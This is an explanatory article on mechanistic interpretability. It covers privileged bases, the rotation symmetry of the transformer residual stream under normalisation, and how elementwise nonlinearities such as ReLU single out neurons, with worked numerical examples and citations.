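# Privileged Bases and Whether Neurons Are the Natural Units of Neural Networks

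## What is a privileged basis?

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is called an activation vector. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, is largely an attempt to make sense of these vectors. A basis is a set of axes used to write such a vector as numbers. A basis is privileged if something in the network's architecture, training or learned solution distinguishes it from other bases that could describe the same vector equally well.

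Suppose a hidden layer, meaning any layer between the input and the output, holds the numbers (0.2, 3.1, −0.7, ...) for some sentence. The 3.1 might mean something by itself. For example, the second entry might be large whenever the text is in French and close to zero otherwise. But the 3.1 might instead depend on the choice of axes, like a house's east coordinate on a surveyor's grid, which changes when the surveyor rotates the grid even though the house stays where it is.

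De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the axes are arbitrary, inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals no more than a random direction would, and that if the axes are privileged, methods that ignore them miss real structure. Whether the axes are privileged also bears on how many parts a network has, which matters for global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that requires many specialised systems working in parallel.

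### One point in two sets of axes

Two numbers are enough to show the problem, because a vector with two entries is a position on a sheet of paper. Take the activation vector (3, 4): three units along the horizontal axis and four up the vertical one. Now draw a second pair of axes on the same sheet, turned counter-clockwise by about 53 degrees. One unit along the new first axis is the step (0.6, 0.8) in the old numbers, and one unit along the new second axis is the step (−0.8, 0.6). To find each new coordinate, multiply the old entries by the entries of the new axis and add up:

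3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0

The point that was (3, 4) is now (5, 0), though the dot on the paper has not moved. Another input to the same layer might give (4, 3), which becomes (4.8, −1.4) in the new axes. A researcher who collects the inputs with a large second number would therefore collect both in the old axes and neither in the new ones.

A change of axes like this is a rotation. It preserves lengths, distances and angles, along with anything that depends only on them, but it can change the individual entries of a vector. Both vectors have length 5 in either description, and the distance between them is about 1.41 in either. Some standard measures for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, use only distances between activation vectors. De Varda and colleagues point out that these measures give the same result for every rotated version of a network, so they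 cannot detect whether any of its axes are special.

A subspace is a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region of the activation space, considered without a choice of axes inside it. If the example vector is given a third entry and becomes (3, 4, 2), turning the first two axes as before changes it to (5, 0, 2). The point's coordinates in the plane of the first two axes have changed, but the plane is the same. In a network whose vectors have thousands of entries, an interesting plane may lie at a slant to all of the axes, so that moving within it changes every entry a little. Researchers have found, for instance, that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two coordinates locate a day in the circle's plane, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one pair of axes in that plane over another.

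### The parts of a transformer

Most of the debate concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the network has learned for that token. Each layer then adds something to it, in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the steps for layer ℓ as

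h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

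*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers exchange information only through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Both operations are linear. A rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before each read, but apart from a variable scaling factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

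Attention moves information between token positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a short query, key and value vector from the stream at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add to one. It uses these weights to average the values, and writes the result back to the stream at the current position. The short vectors often have only 64 or 128 entries, so each head works with a small subspace of the stream, and two heads can use separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

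The MLP works on each position separately, in three stages. An up-projection, which is a matrix multiplication, expands the stream vector into a longer list, typically four times as long. An elementwise nonlinearity then acts on every entry of the long list by itself. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Finally a down-projection, another matrix multiplication, brings the list back to the length of the residual stream. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, use a compact form of this that leaves out constant terms:

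y = σ(xK)V

Here x is the input, y the output, K the up-projection, V the down-projection and σ the nonlinearity. A neuron is one entry of the long list in the middle. Each neuron has its own column of K, its key vector, which fixes what the neuron responds to, and its own row of V, its value vector, which fixes what it adds to the stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention.)

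Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 4), as in the rotation example, and one neuron has the key vector (0.6, 0.8). Its input is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which ReLU leaves at 5. If its value vector is (0.1, −0.2), the neuron adds 5 × (0.1, −0.2) = (0.5, −1) to the stream. A second neuron with the key vector (0, −1) has the input −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so it adds nothing. An MLP with only these two neurons would change the stream to (3.5, 3). The first neuron is an axis of the MLP's hidden layer, but its key vector is not aligned with either axis of the residual stream.

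### Four candidates for the unit

The network's natural unit could be a residual coordinate, a neuron, a feature direction, or a subspace. On the first view, each residual coordinate, which is one entry of the residual-stream vector, has its own meaning. On the second, the network's working parts are its neurons, the entries on which the nonlinearity acts one by one. On the third, the parts are directions in activation space, at any angle, that represent features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French. On the fourth, the parts are whole planes or larger subspaces, and the axes inside them have no significance.

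A feature's direction need not line up with a coordinate axis. Suppose the network represents French text by moving the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and moves it further the more clearly French the text is. The vector (3, 4) is then five steps in the French direction. Neither the 3 nor the 4 alone represents French, and finding the 5 requires knowing the direction. More generally, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. One way to look for such a direction is to compare examples, such as by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a candidate for a gender direction. This method does not depend on the choice of axes.

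Anyone who knows a network's architecture can identify its residual coordinates and neurons, but researchers have to discover feature directions and subspaces, and they can get them wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and attention heads as architectural coordinates, and features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses. Barez and colleagues caution that a language model may have a direction in its residual stream that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, but successful steering does not show that the model represents refusal only there, or that the direction captures the whole representation.

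Researchers are far from agreeing on which candidate to prefer, and their terminology reflects this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses of "feature", including for single neurons, linear directions and the elements of a sparse dictionary (a learned set of directions of which only a few are active on any input). It attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, which includes directions and subspaces. The meaning of "neuron" also varies. De Varda and colleagues use it for the entries of the residual stream, while Elhage and colleagues, in the toy-models paper, typically reserve it for the axes of a privileged basis.

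*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that subspaces capture information that a network spreads over many neurons, and that they have more structure than a collection of separate directions because one subspace can hold a whole family of related features. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that if a network encodes information in subspaces at an angle to the axes, even a careful study of its individual neurons will not be illuminating.

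### Three senses of "privileged"

The word "privileged" covers three claims about a set of axes, and authors often slide from one to another.

In the architectural sense, a basis is privileged if rotating the axes changes the network's function even when the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives word embeddings as an example without a privileged basis. Applying a random invertible matrix M to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with completely different coordinates. An elementwise nonlinearity prevents this. For example, ReLU leaves the vector (4, 3) unchanged, but in rotated axes the same point is (4.8, −1.4), which ReLU turns into (4.8, 0), a different point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) lists MLP neurons, tokens and attention patterns as having privileged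 bases, unlike the residual stream and the queries, keys and values of attention.

A basis is privileged in the training sense if the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, treats its axes differently from rotated ones. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. This can privilege a basis even where the architecture does not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examine why a few residual coordinates take extreme values, although nothing in the transformer's equations distinguishes them from the others, and tentatively attribute this to Adam.

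The outcome sense concerns the trained network, and de Varda and colleagues split it into two versions. In convergence, the same axes recur in independently trained networks, or even in a network and a brain. In content, the axes line up with features that people can interpret, so only this version requires a list of features to compare the axes with. Both can be tested by rotating the network's activation vectors at random and checking whether individual axes then match the other system, or the features, less well than before. A feature can align with the axes to different degrees. It lies exactly along an axis if its direction has a single non-zero entry, as (0, 1) does, and partly along the axes if only a few of its many entries are non-zero.

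An architecture can privilege a basis without the trained network's features aligning with it, as Elhage and colleagues stress in the toy-models paper. The nonlinearity encourages features to align with the neurons, but they often do not, partly because a layer may have more features to represent than it has neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, studied image-recognition networks and found that retraining the later layers could not make up for a random rotation of an earlier one, so the axes mattered. Yet networks that started from different random weights did not arrive at the same axes.

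It is less clear whether interpretable axes require a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis "a minimal condition" for it to make sense to ask whether a single axis is interpretable. If they mean privileged by architecture, the condition looks too strict. De Varda and colleagues applied their rotation test to the residual stream, where the architecture favors almost no particular basis, and the original axes still matched the targets slightly but consistently better than random rotations did. Most of that advantage developed during training.

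## Why are the coordinates of the residual stream thought to be arbitrary?

The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are thought to be arbitrary because, if we ignore normalisation, every layer reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix, and no layer acts on its entries one at a time. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues conclude that one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. They note that this is unusual, since even ResNets, image-recognition networks that also pass along a running sum, apply nonlinear functions either to that sum or wherever a layer accesses it.

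### Rotating the stream and the weights together

Take the compact form of an MLP layer again:

y = σ(xK)V

K holds the neurons' key vectors and V their value vectors, and the layer changes the stream from x to x + y. Let R be a rotation matrix whose columns are the new axes, so that xR lists the stream's coordinates in those axes. The inverse matrix R⁻¹ turns everything back, so multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing. Now make three replacements:

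x′ = xR

K′ = R⁻¹K

V′ = VR

The inputs to the neurons stay the same, because the rotation cancels:

x′K′ = xRR⁻¹K = xK

Since every neuron receives the same number as before, the nonlinearity σ produces the same activations. The rotation reappears only when the layer writes its output:

y′ = σ(x′K′)V′ = σ(xK)VR = yR

Adding this to the stream gives

x′ + y′ = xR + yR = (x + y)R

The new stream is therefore the old result, x + y, written in the rotated axes. This holds even though σ is nonlinear, because the input to σ does not depend on R.

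Attention works the same way. Applying R⁻¹ before a head's query, key and value matrices gives the head the same queries, keys and values, and therefore the same attention weights. Applying R after its output matrix rotates what it writes. Multiplying the token embeddings by R starts the stream in the rotated axes, and applying R⁻¹ before the final matrix leaves the score of every possible next token unchanged.

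All of these changes have to use the same R because the stream passes from one layer to the next by plain addition. *ARO* (2026), a work on optimisers, describes the result as an exact invariance under a coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, can use a different rotation for each block of layers only because it inserts an extra matrix into the residual connection to convert from one set of axes to the next.

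We can check the introduction's example by hand, with a stream of (3, 4) and axes turned by about 53 degrees. The matrix R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and R⁻¹ has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). We call the two neurons A and B, and give B the value vector (0.5, 0).

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Key vector of A | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
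| Key vector of B | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Value vector of A | (0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| Value vector of B | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Inputs to A and B | 5 and −4 | 5 and −4 |
| Activations after ReLU | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Vector added to the stream | (0.5, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| Stream after the layer | (3.5, 3) | (4.5, −1) |

The last row matches the algebra, since rotating (3.5, 3) gives 3.5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.5 and 3.5 × (−0.8) + 3 × 0.6 = −1. The same holds for the input (4, −3), which activates B instead of A. In the original axes, B receives 3 and the stream becomes (5.5, −3). In the rotated axes, the input is (0, −5), B again receives 3, and the stream becomes (0.9, −6.2), which is (5.5, −3) rotated.

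The weights have to rotate with the stream. If the stream changed from (3, 4) to (5, 0) but the key vectors stayed the same, neuron A would receive 3 instead of 5, and the network would compute something different.

### How large the symmetry is

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights and activations that leaves its input-output function the same. Without normalisation, the residual stream has far more symmetries than rotations. The derivation uses only the fact that R is invertible, so any invertible matrix M can replace R, even one that changes lengths and angles by stretching some axes and not others. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate, the stream (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), A's key vector becomes (0.3, 0.8), and A still receives 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

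*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses these symmetries to prove a limit on what an attacker can learn about a network from its outputs alone. Two models that differ only by one of these symmetries give identical outputs, so the attacker cannot tell which one is running.

The normalisation before each read rules out most of the stretches. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent open models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is its length divided by the square root of the number of entries. For (3, 4) this is about 3.54, so the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13). The rotated vector (5, 0) has the same length, so it is divided by the same number to give (1.41, 0), which is (0.85, 1.13) in the rotated axes. Rotating and then normalising therefore gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. The same is true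 of reflections, such as reversing the sign of one coordinate, because they also preserve length.

In a transformer with RMSNorm, stretching a single coordinate of the residual stream changes the network's behaviour. Doubling the first coordinate multiplies the root mean square of (3, 4) by 1.44, but it multiplies that of (4, 3) by 1.71. RMSNorm would therefore shrink a neuron's input by a factor that depends on the stream vector, and no fixed change to the weights could compensate. Multiplying every coordinate by the same positive factor is allowed, because RMSNorm removes that factor. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses these symmetries to line up separately trained models before averaging their weights. For RMSNorm transformers, it allows one rotation or reflection, shared by all layers, and one positive scaling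 factor for the whole stream.

The learned gains in RMSNorm don't make the coordinates special, because they can be absorbed into the next matrix. After dividing, RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, which does treat the coordinates separately. But the layer's reading matrix then multiplies the result, and the gains and that matrix together are equivalent to a single different matrix. With gains of 2 and 0.5, for example, a neuron with the key vector (0.6, 0.8) behaves exactly like a neuron with the key vector (1.2, 0.4) and no gains. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models in low precision, folds the gains into the neighbouring weights in this way before it rotates anything.

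Sweeney (2026), in the Sideplane AI preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that most rotations are ruled out if the gains stay where they are. A rotation would have to turn each list of gains into another list of gains, but it generally produces a full matrix instead. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only changes of coordinates still allowed are reordering them and flipping the signs of some. Sweeney checked the gains in five public models and found ties within single layers, but no two coordinates that tied in every layer. He also randomly reordered coordinates and flipped signs in several well-known models, and the output scores changed by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error.

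The stored format of a model with RMSNorm therefore picks out its coordinates, up to order and sign, but the function that the model computes does not. The coordinates are still not privileged in the architectural sense, because that sense allows adjustments to neighbouring weights, such as folding in the gains. The stored format matters more for copying a list of important coordinates from one model to another, which is the use Sweeney has in mind.

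LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the entries from every entry before it divides. For example, (3, 4, 2) has the average 3 and becomes (0, 1, −1). This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, 1), the direction in which all entries are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why LayerNorm does not allow arbitrary rotations. Turning the first two axes as before changes (3, 4, 2) to (5, 0, 2), and subtracting the average then gives roughly (2.67, −2.33, −0.33). This vector has length 3.56, whereas (0, 1, −1) has length 1.41. Rotation preserves length, so the two are not the same vector in different axes.

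The rotations that still work are those that leave the all-ones direction unchanged or reverse it. In three dimensions, these include every rotation about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1). In larger streams, the restriction removes very little freedom. Specifying a rotation of a stream with 1,280 entries takes 818,560 independent angles, and 817,281 of them remain free when one direction must stay fixed. The all-ones direction also makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so it gives no reason to prefer one residual coordinate over another.

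Rewriting the network can also remove this exception. Because every layer subtracts the average before using its input, anything written along the all-ones direction has no effect on later layers. *SliceGPT* therefore builds the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that they write nothing in that direction. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm followed by gains and constant terms. Once these are folded into the next linear layer, any rotation of the residual stream leaves the network's output unchanged, as long as the weights are rotated to match.

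Even the number of coordinates is partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the same algebra works if R has more columns than rows, as long as it still preserves lengths. The result is a wider network that computes the same function. For example, a length-preserving map can send (3, 4) to (−0.67, 3.33, 3.67), which also has length 5. Every stream vector would then have three coordinates instead of two, but the vectors would all lie on a tilted two-dimensional plane.

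### Rotating a trained model

Mathematically, the symmetry is exact, but computers round numbers, and rounding acts on each coordinate separately. Some researchers had suggested that transformers favour certain coordinates for this reason. Numbers of similar size can be added more accurately, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage and colleagues tested whether rotation harms a trained model in practice.

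They used a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 entries, and changed its normalisation to make the symmetry exact. The modified version did not subtract the average and had a single learned scale instead of one for each coordinate. Models trained with it performed as well as models with ordinary LayerNorm. The researchers then generated a random rotation and applied it, or its inverse, to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

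The unrotated model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Random rotations raised the loss slightly on average, but the increase was much smaller than the differences between models trained from different random starting weights. So rounding in a forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) does not make the model depend on its axes.

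This check covers only the forward pass, and rounding might still matter during training, which the same paper examines separately. The check also used a modified normalisation, so for models with ordinary LayerNorm or with separate gains, the argument relies on the conversions described above. Those conversions have been used a good deal in practice. *QuaRot* rotates language models before storing their numbers in 4 bits, and *SliceGPT* chooses a rotation based on a sample of data and then deletes some of the rotated coordinates. The effects of rounding to 4 bits and deleting coordinates depend heavily on the choice of axes, so these methods rotate the model first. They can use any rotation because the full-precision model computes the same function in every rotated basis.

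### What the symmetry leaves open

The argument shows that the architecture gives no reason for a residual coordinate to have its own meaning, but training can still make coordinates differ. According to the 2023 paper, if the network's axes were random, a feature should spread out, with about 1/√d of its size in each of the d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates that is about 3 per cent, so a feature that moved the stream by 20 units would typically change a single coordinate by about half a unit. Trained models depart from this pattern, most visibly in a few coordinates with extreme values.

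Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on interpretability methods, argues against the common inference that this makes the stream "linear" in some useful sense. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at one layer, the later layers respond through their nonlinearities and normalisation, so the final effect need not be proportional to the vector. Neuron B in the example shows this. When the stream is (3, 4), B's input is −4 and its activation is 0. Adding (0, −2) raises the input to −2, and the activation is still 0. Adding three times as much, (0, −6), raises the input to 2, and B starts to write to the stream.

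The note concludes that researchers should judge steering and similar methods by their results, and should not cite the architecture in their defence. The rotation argument still holds, because it requires only a matrix at the start and end of each layer, whatever happens in between. But the note's conclusion does mean that the symmetry cannot be used as evidence that features are directions, or that moving along a direction has a predictable effect.

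Some directions in the stream are still special, even though it has no privileged axes. The weights define many of them, including the tokens' embedding vectors and the neurons' key and value vectors. Each possible next token also has an output vector, and the final layer computes the token's score by taking the dot product of this vector with the normalised stream. When the stream rotates, all of these vectors rotate with it, as the key and value vectors do in the table above. Their individual entries change, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same.

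A researcher can therefore study these angles without choosing any axes. In the example, A's key and value vectors point partly in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, is about −0.45 in both columns of the table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reports that in real models this cosine is very negative for some neurons. Such a neuron responds to a direction in the stream and then subtracts from it, which the paper suggests may clear out information so that other layers can reuse the space. The same paper found that the token embeddings and output vectors mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest for communication between layers. This finding is about subspaces, so it also holds in any rotated axes.

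These special directions cannot replace the axes, because there are far too many for any set of perpendicular axes to line up with them all. A stream with 1,280 entries has only 1,280 perpendicular axes, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 embedding vectors. There are even more neurons. With four neurons per stream entry in each MLP, by layer 25 the earlier layers have written to the stream along roughly 100 times as many value vectors as it has dimensions.

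One kind of quantity does not depend on the stream's axes at all. Multiplying the writing matrix of one layer, V₁, by the reading matrix of a later layer, K₂, gives what the 2021 paper calls virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Any change of axes cancels out of the product:

V₁′K₂′ = V₁RR⁻¹K₂ = V₁K₂

Suppose neuron A is in the first layer and a later neuron has the key vector (0, −1). In the original axes, the virtual weight between them is 0.1 × 0 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.2. In the rotated axes, it is (−0.1) × (−0.8) + (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.2. Normalisation aside, each unit of activation in A adds 0.2 to the later neuron's input along this direct path. Virtual weights stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates, including stretches that change angles, so they would also be unchanged by the wider range of coordinate changes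 allowed in a network without normalisation. They connect two particular neurons without referring to any residual coordinate.

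## How does an elementwise nonlinearity single out neurons?

A rotation of the residual stream cancels because every layer starts with a matrix that can undo it. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on the neurons' inputs, with no matrix in between. Rotating the hidden layer would therefore leave the network unchanged only if the down-projection could undo the rotation after the nonlinearity, which it can't do except for a few special rotations, such as those that only reorder the neurons.

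### ReLU before and after a rotation

Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), and a rotation turns this vector counter-clockwise by 45 degrees. The rotation takes any vector (a, b) to (0.71a − 0.71b, 0.71a + 0.71b). The result depends on whether ReLU comes first or second:

ReLU, then rotation: (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and then (0.71, 0.71)

Rotation, then ReLU: (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it at (1.41, 0)

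ReLU sets the −1 to zero in the original axes, but it leaves the rotated vector unchanged because that vector has no negative entries. The two results have lengths 1 and 1.41, so no rotation could turn one into the other.

No down-projection matrix can repair the difference, as the input (−1, 1) shows. In the original network, the second neuron has activation 1 and writes its value vector to the stream. In the rotated network, the inputs to the neurons are (−1.41, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and every matrix maps (0, 0) to zero. Adding a constant doesn't help either, because the rotated network also turns (−2, 2) into (0, 0), while the original neuron writes twice as much for it as for (−1, 1).

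Some other changes leave the layer's output the same. Two neurons can swap places if their key and value vectors swap together. We can also multiply a neuron's key vector by a positive number and divide its value vector by the same number. For the stream (3, 4), neuron A from the earlier example has activation 5 and writes (0.5, −1). If its key vector doubles to (1.2, 1.6) and its value vector halves to (0.05, −0.1), its activation is 10 and it still writes (0.5, −1). A negative factor doesn't work. For example, a factor of −1 would make the input to ReLU −5, which ReLU would replace with 0.

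### Which changes pass through a nonlinearity

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the permitted changes for a range of nonlinearities. Write z for the list of neuron inputs. A matrix A passes through the nonlinearity σ if there is a second matrix B such that, for every z,

σ(zA) = σ(z)B

We can then replace the up-projection K with KA and the down-projection V with B⁻¹V without changing the function the network computes.

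They proved that for almost any nonlinearity, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by its own factor. The theorem requires that σ is neither constant nor a straight line, and that it has a slope everywhere except at finitely many points. To see why, suppose that a new neuron mixes two old ones, so that its input is pz₁ + qz₂ with neither p nor q equal to zero. If A passes through, the new neuron's activation must equal a weighted sum rσ(z₁) + sσ(z₂), plus terms for any other neurons. Now ask how fast each side changes as z₁ changes, writing σ′ for the slope of σ:

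p σ′(pz₁ + qz₂) = r σ′(z₁)

If we hold z₁ fixed and vary z₂, the right-hand side stays the same while the argument on the left runs through every number. So σ′ would have to be constant, which makes σ a straight line. Mixing is therefore impossible when σ is nonlinear.

The remaining step is to find the factors λ for which σ(λz) is a fixed multiple μ of σ(z). For ReLU, every positive λ works. Godfrey and colleagues don't list tanh, but their theorem covers it. For tanh, λ can only be 1 or −1, which keeps or flips the neuron's sign. This is because tanh(z) is almost equal to z near zero, so μ must equal λ, and it approaches 1 for large z, so μ must be 1 or −1. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For GeLU, only λ = 1 works.

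| Nonlinearity | Changes to the neurons that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Reordering, and a positive factor for each neuron |
| GeLU | Reordering |
| Sigmoid | Reordering (and sign flips, if the next layer's constant term can change) |
| Tanh | Reordering and sign flips |
| Powers such as z² or z³ | Reordering, and any non-zero factor for each neuron |
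| Tanh of the vector's length, times its direction | Any rotation or reflection |

For ReLU, these symmetries are enough to recover the neuron axes. Reordering and positive rescaling only turn the axis directions into one another. Godfrey and colleagues proved that any other finite set of directions with this property can contain only axis directions and their opposites. The direction (0.6, 0.8) cannot belong to such a set, because multiplying its first entry by 2, 3, 4 and so on produces a new direction each time. The neuron basis is therefore privileged in the architectural sense, but only up to order and scale. Because the scale is arbitrary, the raw activation of a ReLU neuron has no meaning by itself. In the example above, neuron A's activation was 5 in one version of the network and 10 in the other.

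The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but in practice the axes can matter to different degrees. GeLU almost allows positive rescaling, especially for large positive inputs. Doubling an input of 1 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, where exact rescaling would give 1.68, but doubling an input of 3 gives 6.00, where exact rescaling would give 5.99. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of removing them, has the same permitted changes for every slope below 1. At a slope of 1 it is the identity, so every invertible matrix is permitted. A network with a slope of 0.99 has privileged neurons according to the theorem, though rotating them would barely change its output.

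Godfrey and colleagues also tested the distinction on a small trained image classifier with ReLU neurons. They transformed the inputs to one layer of neurons, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation. This result agrees with the retraining test by Brown, Vyas and Bansal described in the introduction.

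### Moving the axes of the nonlinearity

If neurons are special only because the nonlinearity acts along their axes, then an activation function without special axes should make them ordinary. The last row of the table shows such a function, which applies tanh to a vector's length and keeps its direction. It takes (1, −1), which has length 1.41, to (0.63, −0.63), which has length 0.89. Rotating this output by 45 degrees gives (0.89, 0). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which the function also takes to (0.89, 0). The order doesn't matter because the function scales each vector by a factor that depends only on its length. RMSNorm allows rotations for the same reason.

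Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, proposes a family of networks built from functions of this kind, but the experiments in the paper use tanh along a different set of axes. If b₁, b₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1, the modified function is

σ(x) = tanh(x·b₁) b₁ + tanh(x·b₂) b₂ + ...

A rotated tanh computes the coordinate of x along each new axis, applies tanh to each coordinate, and converts the result back to the original axes. With the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the vector (3, 4) has coordinates 5 and 0, so the output is very close to (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary tanh would give about (1, 1).

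Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. For pairs of the nonlinearity's axes, he rotated a direction through a full circle in the plane they span and measured the share of vectors within about 26 degrees of it at each angle. In the main network, which had 24 neurons, this share was very low before training. After training, it rose and fell regularly, with peaks at the nonlinearity's axes. The peaks reached about 90 per cent of the vectors in some planes but stayed near zero in many others. The regular pattern did not appear when Bird repeated the sweep on a 10-neuron network using random axes or the axes in which the numbers were stored.

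The setup ruled out some other explanations. The main network had no activation function before the short vector, so tanh could not have pushed the vectors towards its axes directly. Only training could, by changing the weights. Bird also avoided Adam, normalisation and regularisation, which might have introduced other special axes.

Part of this result follows from algebra. Applying tanh along rotated axes is equivalent to rotating the vector, applying ordinary tanh and rotating back, and the neighbouring weights can absorb both rotations. Bird's random starting weights and his optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, treat all rotations alike, so the modified network should train like an ordinary one with its activations written in different coordinates. The experiment provides evidence that the vectors gather around the axes at all, which the algebra does not imply.

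The vectors did not always gather along the special directions. Bird's method also allows more special directions than there are dimensions. With 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, the small networks' vectors avoided the special directions, while the larger networks' vectors lined up with them. With many more directions than dimensions, the vectors lined up with the special directions in some networks and avoided them in others. So the nonlinearity determines which directions are special, but even in these small networks it does not guarantee that representations lie along them.

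Godfrey and colleagues removed the nonlinearity at one point in a much larger image classifier. They then gradually rotated the axes and counted how many units matched a single concept from a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU after adding each block's output to the running sum, the count fell as the axes turned. It did not fall in a version trained without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, another image network with no activation function at that point. The original axes therefore had no advantage in the two networks without the ReLU, but those networks were also less interpretable overall, with far fewer matching units in any set of axes.

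### Does the function fix the neurons?

The permitted changes turn one set of weights into another, a layer at a time. They don't rule out that a network with completely different neurons could compute the same function. If one could, the neurons would be special to each network but not to the function they compute.

The mathematician Héctor Sussmann settled the question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for networks with one input and one output, which compute

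f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + ... + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Neuron i has incoming weight bᵢ, constant term cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. Sussmann identified four ways a neuron can be redundant. If aᵢ is zero, the neuron has no effect, and if bᵢ is zero, it only adds a constant. If two neurons have the same incoming weight and constant term, or if one neuron's values are the negatives of the other's, a single neuron can replace both. Sussmann proved that if none of these conditions holds, no smaller network of this type computes the same function, and every network of the same size that computes it has the same neurons, apart from their order and signs.

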